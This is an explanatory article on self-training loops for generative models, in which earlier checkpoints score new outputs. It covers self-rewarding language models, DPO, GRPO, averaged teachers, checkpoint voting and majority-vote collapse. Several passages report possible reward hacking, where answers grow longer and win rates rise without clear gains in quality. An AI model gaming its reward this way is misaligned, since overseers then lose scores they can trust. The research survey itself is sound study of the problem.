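# Self-training loops in which a generative model's earlier checkpoints label its new outputs

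## What is the loop, step by step?

A self-training loop is a procedure for improving a machine-learning model using its own outputs. The model produces new material, a labeller scores it, training shifts the model towards whatever scored well, and the cycle repeats. Here, the labeller is a group of earlier versions of the model, saved at intervals during training. Nobody has to grade each output by hand or build a second model to do it, but every judgement comes from the same line of models as the outputs.

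Researchers have hardly tested that exact scheme on language models, but they have tested close variants: a single model that grades itself, a current model checked against its immediate predecessor, a slowly averaged copy of the model, and several models trained side by side.

Interest in such loops comes largely from the limits of human labelling. Expert labels are expensive, and once a model nears human ability in some domain, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons. It defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the products of earlier rounds. The definition allows outside components, such as a separate reward model or an answer checker, as long as the whole process runs automatically. A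 loop in which only the model's own past versions do the labelling is a strict case of self-improvement.

### How a model generates and learns

A generative model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into probabilities over possible outputs. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a completion, both made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given everything before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can give different completions on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At 0 the program always takes the most likely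 token, and at higher values it draws less likely tokens more often. Self-training depends on this variation because a labeller can only pick the better of two outputs if they differ.

Training changes a model's weights so that chosen texts become more probable. In pretraining, those texts are a very large body of existing writing. Post-training, the later stage that makes the model useful to people, uses smaller, more targeted datasets, first demonstrations of good answers and then judgements about which answers are better. In the classic method, people compare pairs of outputs, engineers train a separate reward model on the comparisons, and that reward model scores new outputs during training.

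A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, which engineers can save at any time. It assigns the same probabilities when loaded a year later. A checkpoint that can follow instructions can grade answers as well as generate them. Lambert describes the usual arrangement, "LLM-as-a-judge", in which the prompt contains grading instructions, the user's question and the answers, and the model writes a verdict.

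### One round in notation

Write M_0 for the starting model and M_t for the model after t rounds. A round is one pass through three steps.

1. M_t receives a prompt x and generates several outputs, y_1 to y_N.
2. A labeller built from some or all of M_0, M_1, …, M_t scores the outputs.
3. Training on the scored outputs turns M_t into M_(t+1), which joins its predecessors in storage.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar loop with a label function z, which equals 1 if the first of two outputs is better and 0 if the second is. The value of z can come from human comparisons, an outside model such as GPT-4 or the model's own judgments of its outputs. Only the source of z differs between these cases, so an experimenter can swap the labeller while holding the generating and training steps fixed.

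The simplest self-contained choice is to let M_t label alone. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this case by treating each round as an operator that maps the current model to the next, so the final model is the result of applying all the operators in turn. The reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that M_t assigns to it. A high reward therefore means that the output is typical of the model, and a wrong output also gets a high reward if the model is confident in it.

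A pseudo-label is a label that a model supplies and that training then treats as correct. The idea comes from an older branch of machine learning, to which the term *self-training* originally referred. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a teacher model learns from examples with true labels and predicts labels for unlabelled examples, and a student model learns from those predictions. The student then becomes the next teacher. Practitioners often keep only the teacher's high-confidence predictions. The unlabelled examples in that setting are given in advance, whereas a generative loop makes its own examples as well as its own labels, so an error can enter at either point.

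### From labels to updates

Two training methods recur throughout the literature on these loops. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from preference pairs: two outputs for one prompt, one marked better than the other. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen reference copy. Call the result a for the preferred output and b for the other. The loss for the pair is

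loss = −log σ(β(a − b))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how firmly the reference copy holds the model back. Lowering the loss widens the gap between a and b. The preferred output need not become more probable in absolute terms; Lambert notes that both probabilities can fall, the rejected one further.

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO makes the largest updates on pairs that the model in training currently ranks in the opposite order from the label. This is sensible when the labels are reliable but risky with pseudo-labels, because when a label is false, DPO treats the model's correct ranking as a mistake to fix.

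Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, needs scores rather than pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, sampled 64 outputs for each question and scored them, then subtracted the group's mean from each score and divided by the standard deviation. Training makes outputs that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. If every output in a group has the same score, the model learns nothing from the reward on that question. GRPO also normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The multi-round version in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty limits how far the model moves within a round but doesn't directly limit how far it moves over all rounds.

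### The one-model loop: self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which gave this line of work its name, used the same model to generate outputs and judge them. Training started from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B. M_0 is the raw pretrained model, which neither generated nor judged outputs. M_1 is M_0 after supervised training on seed data. M_2 is M_1 after DPO on pairs that M_1 generated and judged, and M_3 is M_2 after DPO on pairs that M_2 generated and judged. The three published iterations therefore include two rounds of self-labelling.

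The seed data combined 3,200 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, with 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, the team had a fine-tuned model write justifications and scores for answers that humans had ranked, then kept those whose order agreed with the human rankings. This filter brought human judgement in from the start. When the team left the grading examples out, the model's scores tended to settle at 4 out of 5, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs.

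In the main run, a fixed helper model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. The current model generated four answers to each prompt and graded each answer out of five, following instructions to add points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because sampled grades vary, the team averaged three per answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, and the team discarded ties. This gave 3,964 pairs for training M_2 and 6,942 for training M_3. Another outside model, Claude 2, compared outputs from successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop training, so the loop was not entirely self-contained.

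The wording of the grading instructions strongly affected how well the model judged answers. With the additive instructions, the baseline model, trained only on the 3,200 seed answers, ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people had. With instructions that asked it to choose among five described quality levels, it matched people on 26.6%. Training on pairs of answers also mattered, since the model did no better than the baseline when the team instead added 11,254 self-generated answers with perfect scores to the supervised training data.

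| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | MT-Bench score out of 10 | Pairs ordered as people ordered them | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 | 9.94% | 6.78 | 78.7% | 60.27% |
| M_2 | 15.38% | 7.01 | 80.4% | 59.29% |
| M_3 | 20.44% | 7.25 | 81.7% | 57.70% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench test open-ended answering, with GPT-4 as the grader. GPT-4 also judged direct comparisons between the models. M_2 beat M_1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M_3 beat M_2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%, with the rest tied. A blind comparison on 50 prompts, judged by the researchers themselves, also favored the later models.

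The column on agreement with people drew the most attention because it suggested that the model became a better judge without any new examples of judging. But two self-labelled rounds added only 3.0 points of agreement, compared with the 13.6 points that the human-filtered grading examples had added before the loop began. Performance on school mathematics fell slightly, and Yuan and colleagues found no improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning in AlpacaEval. They concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

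The average length of answers on AlpacaEval also rose, from 1,092 for M_1 to 1,552 for M_2 and 2,552 for M_3. Human and machine judges are known to favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the gain in win rate. Yuan and colleagues raised this possibility, and left open whether the loop was prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score should measure.

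The study's results are dated, because its base model and the systems it overtook on the leaderboard, including Claude 2 and an early GPT-4, are several generations old. Later work kept its cycle of generating, judging and DPO but changed the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding that also trains the model on the quality of its own judgements. *CREAM*, by Wang and colleagues, applies the loop to models of about 7 billion weights. Models of that size often cannot follow a grading prompt well, so *CREAM* derives preferences from probabilities, scoring each output by how much more likely it is under the current model than under a reference model.

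### Several earlier checkpoints as the labeller

Now change one part. M_t still generates and DPO still trains, but the scores come from several saved versions. The following round uses invented numbers. The current model is M_2, and the prompt asks how a vaccine produces immunity. M_2 generates output A, which is short and correct, and output B, which is longer and better organised but contains a false statement about antibodies. M_0, M_1 and M_2 each grade both out of five. (Here M_0 is a model that can already follow a grading prompt, unlike the raw M_0 of the Llama study.)

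| Labeller | Output A | Output B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_0 | 4 | 2 | A |
| M_1 | 4 | 3 | A |
| M_2 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Mean of the three | 3.67 | 3.00 | A |

With three checkpoints labeling, A is preferred and B is rejected. In a one-model loop, M_2 alone would have labeled B as preferred, and training would have made false statements of this kind more likely. DPO then begins with M_2 as the reference copy. At the first step, the model in training is identical to M_2, so a and b are both zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, a becomes 0.69 and b becomes −0.69. With β at 0.1, the value in the Llama study, the loss falls to 0.626. Such shifts, repeated over thousands of pairs, produce M_3.

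How the scores are combined can change the result. If M_2 had given A a 2 and B a 5, both means would be 3.33 and the tie rule would discard the pair, but a majority vote would still choose A by two to one.

Real checkpoints do disagree in this way. Wang and colleagues give an example of two answers that people rate highly but that the same model ranks in opposite orders in different rounds. They treat such a conflict as a sign that neither answer is clearly better, and *CREAM*, which compares the current model with its immediate predecessor, weakens the label accordingly. *ConsistRM* (2026) is closer to a checkpoint ensemble. It trains a model to judge pairs of answers and stores the pseudo-labels each pair received in earlier iterations, starting with the initial model's. The average of these stored labels forms part of the new label. Stored labels are enough there because the same pairs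 recur. New outputs from M_t have no stored labels, so the old checkpoints have to be loaded and run on them.

One of the two benefits people hope for from the change is steadier labels. The Llama study already averaged three gradings, but all three came from the same weights, so averaging reduced random variation from sampling but not the errors those weights make consistently. Taking one grading from each of three checkpoints requires the same number of gradings and might also average out quirks specific to a single round.

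The other hope is that using earlier checkpoints will reduce self-confirmation, in which a model's early mistakes become its training data and grow stronger. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) appears to report a case of this. A small vision-language model generated seven chains of reasoning per example, the answer they agreed on became the pseudo-label, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. Accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to the chains being too alike, so their consensus reflected the model's biases and each iteration amplified them. The votes came from one model at a time, and checkpoints saved before a mistake set in might have voted against it.

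One worry is that older checkpoints may be poor judges of newer outputs. M_0 learned to grade when the model wrote worse answers, so it may be unable to tell a good answer from a very good one, or may mark down a correct argument that it cannot follow. *DeepSeekMath* raises a similar concern that a reward model may become inadequate as the model being trained changes. It addressed this by continuing to train the reward model on new outputs, mixed with 10% older data. In the invented round above, the two older checkpoints happened to be right. If B's extra statement had been true but unfamiliar to them, the same arithmetic would have rejected the better answer.

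The checkpoints may also make the same mistakes. In the Llama study, M_2 started from the weights of M_1 and M_3 from those of M_2, and all of them shared the same pretraining and seed gradings. If every version overrates long answers, M_0 and M_1 will agree with M_2 on output B, and their unanimous label will be wrong.

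## How can earlier checkpoints be combined into one labeller?

A training loop can run several earlier checkpoints and pool their outputs, or merge their weights into one model. Researchers in image classification and speech recognition tried both methods before anyone applied them to language models. Other designs use a single older checkpoint, either as the judge or as a baseline whose judgement is subtracted from the newest model's.

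### Averaging past predictions

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained image classifiers on datasets in which few images had labels. In each epoch, or pass over the training set, the network outputs a vector z for every image, with one probability per class. Laine and Aila kept a running average Z of these vectors and updated it after each epoch:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z

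The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the average reaches. Because Z starts at zero, the early averages are too small. Dividing Z by 1 − α^t after epoch t corrects this and gives the training target. The loss added the usual classification error on labelled images to the squared difference between output and target on all images. The weight on the squared difference had to rise slowly, over 80 epochs, because the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify the images meaningfully when the weight rose too fast.

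On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, combining outputs from past epochs gave an error rate of 12.16% with labels for 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. Training on the labelled images alone gave 34.85%. A simpler method, which compares two noisy outputs of the current network for the same image, reached 12.36%, so using past epochs helped little. It helped more on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the error with 500 labels was 5.12%, against 6.65% for the simpler method.

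The method also kept accuracy on house numbers above 90% when Laine and Aila randomized 80% of the labels. This is weak evidence about self-labelling, because random errors tend to cancel in an average, while a model's errors in grading its own work are often systematic.

Temporal ensembling needs little memory, because it stores no old weights and its table for CIFAR-10 holds 500,000 numbers, about 2 megabytes. It also needs no extra runs of the network, because it reuses outputs from training. However, it requires the same inputs to come back every epoch, as the answer pairs in *ConsistRM* did.

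### Averaging past weights

Temporal ensembling is also slow on large datasets, because each target changes only once per epoch. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, therefore averaged the weights instead. They called the model in training the student. If θ_t stands for its weights after update t, the teacher's weights θ′_t are

θ′_t = αθ′_(t−1) + (1 − α)θ_t

The teacher is a complete model, so it can label inputs that no earlier checkpoint has processed, including newly generated outputs.

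Expanding the formula gives the student from k updates ago a weight of (1 − α)α^k in the teacher. The weighted average age of these students is α/(1 − α) updates, which is close to 1/(1 − α) when α is near 1. About 63% of the total weight falls within the last 100 updates when α is 0.99, and within the last 10,000 when α is 0.9999. The first checkpoint keeps a share of α^T after T updates. After 300 updates, that share is 5% with α at 0.99 and 97% with α at 0.9999, so the second teacher is still almost a copy of the first checkpoint.

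Tarvainen and Valpola averaged the student's weights with a decay rate of 0.99 early on, when the student was improving quickly and the average needed to drop old weights sooner, and 0.999 later. Useful values spanned about a factor of ten, and performance dropped quickly outside that range. On house numbers with 500 labels, the error fell from temporal ensembling's 5.12% to 4.18%, but on CIFAR-10 it did not improve, at 12.31%. They also warned of confirmation bias, in which the model's own targets carry too much weight in training and stop it from learning anything new.

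In generative models, averaged teachers appear mostly in self-distillation. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns its own probabilities to every possible next token at each point in that answer, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The label is therefore a set of probabilities at each token instead of one grade for the whole answer. Often the teacher is also given information that the student lacks, such as feedback on the answer. *Visual Contrastive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses an averaged teacher without this extra information. The teacher evaluates each answer of a vision-language model twice, once with the image and once with the image's content erased, and the contrast between the two evaluations shapes the target.

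The teacher in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) likewise scores the student's existing answer instead of writing its own. This saves a lot of time, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

*PE-OPSD* (2026) compared values of the decay α on an image generator over 500 updates. Quality was best at 0.999, slightly lower at 0.99 and much worse at 0.9, where the teacher reflects only about the last ten updates. Using the frozen first checkpoint as the teacher worked equally well early on but led to a lower maximum quality. By the formula above, the starting weights made up 61% of the best teacher at the end of the run, and later checkpoints made up the rest.

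*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model. An averaged teacher gave the best results. Training with a frozen teacher was stable but gave weaker results, and training diverged when the current model was its own teacher, because small random changes in its probabilities fed back and grew.

### One older checkpoint at a time

A simpler schedule copies the student into the teacher every N updates and keeps the teacher frozen in between. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared this schedule with averaged and permanently frozen teachers, using self-distillation on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. The scores below are for multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the two columns come from separate runs.

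| Teacher | Accuracy after 100 updates | Accuracy after 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every 2 updates | 22.5% | not run |
| Copied every 10 updates | 66.9% | not run |
| Copied every 50 updates | 75.5% | 0% |
| Averaged, α = 0.96 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Frozen first checkpoint | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Copied only after measured progress | not run | 80.6% |

Copying the student into the teacher every 50 updates looked best at first but then failed completely. The copy at update 150 happened to be made when the student's outputs were unusually random. The teacher then reinforced that behaviour, and by update 189 the model was producing repetitive text. Training on this schedule collapsed in all three repeat runs on chemistry and all three on biology, but not in the runs on physics and tool use. Training with the averaged teacher never collapsed, but the student's outputs kept getting more random.

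The schedule in the last row copies the student into the teacher only if enough updates have passed, the student's average reward has risen since the last copy, and its longest outputs are not much longer than average. It made three copies on chemistry, the last at update 130. Guo and colleagues argue that keeping the teacher completely frozen between copies matters more than its age, because the averaged teacher had the same average age as the one copied every 50 updates but did worse over 100 updates. The gap was 4.2 points on a test of 210 questions, so the comparison needs repeating.

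The results apply only partly to self-labelling, because the training relied on an answer key. The key determined which attempts were successful, and the teacher saw another successful attempt at the same question when there was one. The key also provides the reward that controls copying in the last schedule. The collapse does show a danger of keeping only one old version, since a bad copy overwrites the good one. A loop that stores every checkpoint can still return to an earlier one.

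### A vote of stored checkpoints

Voting keeps the models separate and pools their labels. An early related method comes from speech recognition, where the pseudo-label is a transcript. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2019) trained several models on the same 100 hours of transcribed speech, each from different random starting weights, and used them to transcribe more recordings. Searching for one transcript with a high combined score from all the models became too slow as the number of models grew, so each model transcribed every recording separately. They then trained a new model on one transcript of each recording, picked at random in each epoch.

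Training on 500 hours of noisy speech labelled by four models, with bad transcripts filtered out, cut the word error rate on the noisy test set from 30.4% to 20.1%. A single labeller lowered it to 22.1%, so most of the gain came from self-training itself and about two points from the ensemble. Kahn and colleagues suggest that varied transcripts kept the new model from becoming too confident in any one of them. But the four models were initialised separately, so they probably differed more than checkpoints from a single run would, and the process ran for only one round.

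Later speech systems relabelled their data repeatedly while training a single model, a method called iterative pseudo-labelling. *slimIPL* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021) added a cache of labels from past states of the model. Each training step on unlabelled speech draws a batch from the cache, and the current model then sometimes replaces that batch with a newly labelled one. If the probability of replacement is 0.1, a batch is used about ten times on average before it is replaced. The cache therefore mixes labels from many past versions of the model, though each label comes from only one.

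With only 10 hours of true transcripts, training without the cache diverged, and the model began to output empty transcripts. With the cache, the model reached a word error rate of 14.0% on the harder validation set, compared with 52.3% for training on the 10 hours alone. An averaged teacher with α at 0.999 also prevented divergence and reached 15.0%. The cache used less memory and computation than the averaged teacher because it stored text instead of a second model. With 100 hours of true transcripts, training without the cache or the averaged teacher could match the cache's error rate, so old versions helped most where true labels were scarce.

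In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined a language model's stored checkpoints by vote. They saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. For each question, they drew 64 answers, taking the checkpoints in turn, and chose the most frequent final answer. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this was right more than 21% of the time, against 13% when all 64 answers came from the last checkpoint. Gains on two other competition sets exceeded 7 percentage points. The AIME gain amounts to only two or three problems, but accuracy rose on all three sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

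Li and colleagues used the vote to answer questions, not to train on the winning answers. Their checkpoints also generated their own answers, which takes far more compute than reading existing ones and works only where answers can match exactly. Essays and other open-ended outputs have no most common answer to vote for, so the checkpoints have to grade what M_t wrote. The term "ensemble-based rewards" can mislead here, because *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses it to mean agreement among many samples from one model, with no older checkpoints involved.

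Storing several checkpoints is manageable. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so eight checkpoints take 112. Li and colleagues also tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so only the additional weights need to be stored for each checkpoint. Voting over eight LoRA checkpoints still beat sampling from the last one.

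Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) found in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* that averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints and ensembling the checkpoints both reduced fluctuations in a language model's task scores. If a labeller only needs to be steady, averaging is the better choice because running one model takes less compute than running several. But the averaged model gives a single label, which doesn't show whether the checkpoints would have disagreed.

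### Agreement as a measure of reliability

A program can use that disagreement to decide which labels to trust. *SELF* (2019) did so for image datasets with many wrong labels. It kept a label for supervised training only if it matched the top prediction from a running average of past models and their predictions. Laine and Aila had earlier suggested, but not tested, a similar method that tracks the variance of the predictions as well as their mean and gives more weight to steadier predictions.

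*Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) measured how well such stability predicts whether a pseudo-label is correct. It adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise bird species, and grouped the images by how often their predicted class switched during training. Pseudo-labels were wrong for 97.6% of the least stable images and 7.8% of the most stable. Stability was informative even among high-confidence predictions, where 93.1% of the stable ones were right, compared with 70.6% of the unstable ones.

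Voting already produces the data this filter needs. *CREAM* applies the idea to preference pairs. However, an error that every checkpoint shares passes through the filter, because the label doesn't change between them.

### The change in probability as a score

An older checkpoint can also serve as a baseline. The score of output y for prompt x is then

s(x, y) = β[log M_t(y|x) − log M_(t−1)(y|x)]

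where M_t(y|x) is the probability that M_t assigns to y. Suppose output A has a log-probability of −50 under the older model and −46 under the newer one, while B goes from −30 to −29. B remains far more probable, but A gets the higher score, 4β against β, because the last round of training raised its probability more. The formula comes from the mathematics of DPO: if training reaches its optimum, this quantity equals the reward implied by the preference pairs, up to a constant that is the same for all outputs to one prompt.

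*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop built on this score. The loop started from two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, already trained with DPO on a public preference dataset. In each of two rounds, the current model wrote 16 outputs per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. Half of the training pairs came from the original dataset. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for the smaller model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for the larger. When the models instead graded outputs through a written prompt, as in the Llama study by Yuan and colleagues, the rates after two rounds were 14.1% and 21.8%.

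The raw score favoured longer outputs. The preferred outputs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character, sized so that the average difference nearly vanished. With neither the penalty nor the original pairs, one round on the smaller model achieved only 13.3%, barely above the starting point. Adding the penalty alone raised this to 18.9%. Most of the first round's gain therefore depended on correcting a bias the researchers already knew about. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

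The score agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the smaller model's outputs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that log-ratio scores tend to generalise worse than reward models with a dedicated output for the score, especially when the wording of the texts changes. The two results are consistent if the score works best on text close to the model's training data, which would make it less reliable as outputs change over rounds.

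The choice of baseline matters too. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, used the ratio to pick the best of eight attempts by language models at tasks such as online shopping and customer service. Average success rose from 33.1% to 38.8% for one model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for another, though the researchers chose how to add up the token scores separately for each task. They argue that if the older model is too close to the newer one, the ratio hardly separates good actions from bad, and if it is too far, general differences in style obscure the distinction. In a puzzle game for which they had trained the model themselves, using the exact starting checkpoint as the baseline picked out a successful attempt every time, while a more distant one helped only modestly. That training used rewards from the game, so the ratio reflected an outside signal.

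An older checkpoint's approval raises an output's score in a vote but lowers it in the log ratio. Simply averaging the log ratios over rounds also loses the middle checkpoints. For example, adding log M_1 − log M_0 to log M_2 − log M_1 leaves log M_2 − log M_0, so M_1 cancels out. To keep every checkpoint's contribution, a designer would have to compare each one with the same baseline, such as M_0.

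### What each design costs

The figures below are for a model of 7 billion weights at two bytes each, and exclude the model in training.

| Labeller | Extra storage | Extra work per new output | Use with generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged predictions | A table of past labels | None, but cannot label new outputs | Recurring answer pairs |
| Averaged teacher | 14 GB | One reading | Language, vision-language and image models |
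| One lagged or frozen checkpoint | 14 GB | One reading | Language and image models |
| Vote of K checkpoints | Up to 14 GB each | K readings or K written verdicts | Answering questions, not labelling training data |
| Log ratio | 14 GB | Two readings, or one if the program saved the probabilities while generating | Preference training and choosing among attempts |

### When the model also makes the material

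The image and speech studies used real pictures and recordings as inputs. A wrong pseudo-label could introduce errors into the next version, but the input stayed the same, and a better version could relabel it later. The loss also included some true labels throughout, for 4,000 pictures in one case and 10 hours of speech in another. The labeller assigned one of ten classes or transcribed words that someone had spoken.

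A generative loop loses much of this. M_t generates the outputs, so a labelling error changes both what the next version generates and how it labels. If training makes a good kind of answer rare, the labeller seldom sees it again and has little chance to correct the mistake. Cached labels also become less useful, because the current model may no longer produce the outputs they were assigned to.

Laine and Aila relied heavily on shifting or mirroring each picture, which leaves its correct label unchanged. They wrote that without such changes and the random noise inside the network, there would be much less reason to trust the inferred labels. Text has no equally simple equivalent, but *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Co-rewarding, which checks agreement across variants of a question and can add an averaged teacher. Chen and colleagues kept some fixed data in training by mixing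 in original preference pairs. They tried five proportions on the smaller model, and one half worked best.

### One complete version

The following version combines a vote, an agreement filter and a fixed set of human-labelled pairs. Nobody has tested exactly this combination.

```
inputs: M_0, a first checkpoint that can grade answers
        X, a supply of prompts
        S, preference pairs with human labels
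        K members, N outputs per prompt, T rounds
        weights w, agreement threshold q

store ← [M_0]
for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1:
    members ← M_0 and up to K − 1 of the newest others in store
    D ← empty
    for each prompt x in a fresh batch from X:
        y_1 … y_N ← N outputs sampled from M_t
        for each member m and each output y_n:
            g[m, n] ← grade that m gives y_n
        for each output y_n:
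            score[n] ← sum over m of w[m] × g[m, n]
        b, c ← positions of the highest and lowest scores
        agree ← share of members with g[m, b] > g[m, c]
        if score[b] > score[c] and agree ≥ q:
            add "y_b preferred to y_c for x" to D
    M_(t+1) ← result of DPO on D mixed with S,
              with M_t as starting point and reference
    add M_(t+1) to store
```

With three members and four outputs, each prompt needs 12 grades, as many as in the Llama study. To avoid holding all the members in memory at once, the program can load one member, grade the whole batch with it and then load the next.

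Kahn and colleagues saw gains from combining up to six models, and Li and colleagues from combining eight, but neither study had checkpoints grade another version's outputs. The number of rounds also limits how many checkpoints can be combined. Only M_0 is available in the first round, and three checkpoints are available only from the third, but the Llama study and Chen and colleagues each ran two self-labelled rounds. Runs that short would have to save extra checkpoints within rounds to combine three or more.

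Checkpoints saved a few updates apart will be nearly identical. The teacher copied every two updates failed, which suggests that such a small gap gives little protection. Training for too long between labelling passes can also cause problems. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), 50 epochs between passes made the labels worse. In one setting, their F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten epochs gave the most consistent results, though three sometimes did better late in the run.

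Equal weights favour the older checkpoints, while weights that shrink with age favour the newest model, whose errors the ensemble is meant to catch. In the vaccine example, the correct answer wins under equal weights. If each checkpoint counts half as much as its successor, the two answers tie at 3.43, and shifting any more weight from the older checkpoints to M_2 makes the false answer win.

The pseudocode always keeps the first checkpoint, M_0, so later training cannot change that member of the vote. In an averaged teacher, M_0's share shrinks with every update. Keeping M_0 may limit how far the model can improve, as with the frozen teachers. With three members, the other two can outvote M_0, but if q requires unanimity, M_0 can block every pair that it ranks the other way.

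## Why does a model that labels its own outputs improve at first and then get worse?

When the newest model is the only labeller, self-training raises accuracy, often as fast as training on true answers, but many such loops then lose the whole gain. The early improvement is surprising because all the information in the labels was already in the model's weights. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, reprocessing that information cannot add to it, so the model would seem to have nothing to learn.

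### Learning without new information

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the model improves at first because judging an answer often takes less computation than finding it. A model may give a high rating to an answer that it seldom produces. Finding a model's most likely text is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given text takes only one pass through the model. A loop can therefore sample many answers, score them with little computation and train the model on the best, so that it produces in one attempt answers that used to take many.

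They call this process sharpening. In its simplest form, the score is the log-probability of an answer under the starting model. Let y*(x) be the highest-scoring answer to prompt x. A trained model π is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P_x[π(y*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, for example, the model must put at least 80% of its probability on the top-scoring answer for at least 90% of prompts. The definition does not require that answer to be correct, so sharpening raises accuracy only where the answers the model scores highest tend to be right.

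Self-training is also limited by sampling, because a program can't select an answer that the model never produced. Huang and colleagues measure this limit with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π_0(y*(x)|x), where π_0 is the starting model and y*(x) is the top-scoring answer to prompt x. The coefficient is 20 if that answer has a probability of 5% on every prompt, and 1,000 if the probability is 0.1%. They prove that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Deliberate exploration can overcome this limit, but only under extra assumptions about the model.

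In experiments with seven models, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling on every task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding (generating at temperature 0). Training on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% over greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, after a single round in which the starting model supplied all the scores. Selection sometimes made results worse as the number of samples grew. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most likely answers were short and left out the reasoning.

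### A vote in which the wrong answer wins

When a problem has a definite final answer, the model's outputs are usually labeled by majority vote. Outputs with the same final answer count together, however they are worded. Suppose a model attempts one problem 16 times. Nine outputs end in the same wrong number, five end in the right one and two end in other wrong numbers. The vote makes the most common wrong number the pseudo-label, so those nine outputs get a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0.

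Advantages are the rescaled rewards in GRPO. The mean reward is 9/16 = 0.5625, and the standard deviation is 0.496. The wrong answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5625)/0.496 = +0.88, and every other output gets (0 − 0.5625)/0.496 = −1.13.

| Final answer | Outputs | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong number | 9 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Right number | 5 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
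| Stray numbers | 2 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

The right answer receives the same penalty as the other losing answers. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5 and keeps the other answers in the same proportion to one another.

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that any of 16 outputs is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 98.9% |
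| 2 | 74% | 18% | 96% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 14% |

After ten updates, the right answer has almost vanished from the samples, so even a perfect labeller would rarely find one to reward. GRPO increases the pressure toward agreement by dividing by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 outputs agree, the remaining one gets an advantage of −3.87, and once all 16 agree, every advantage is zero.

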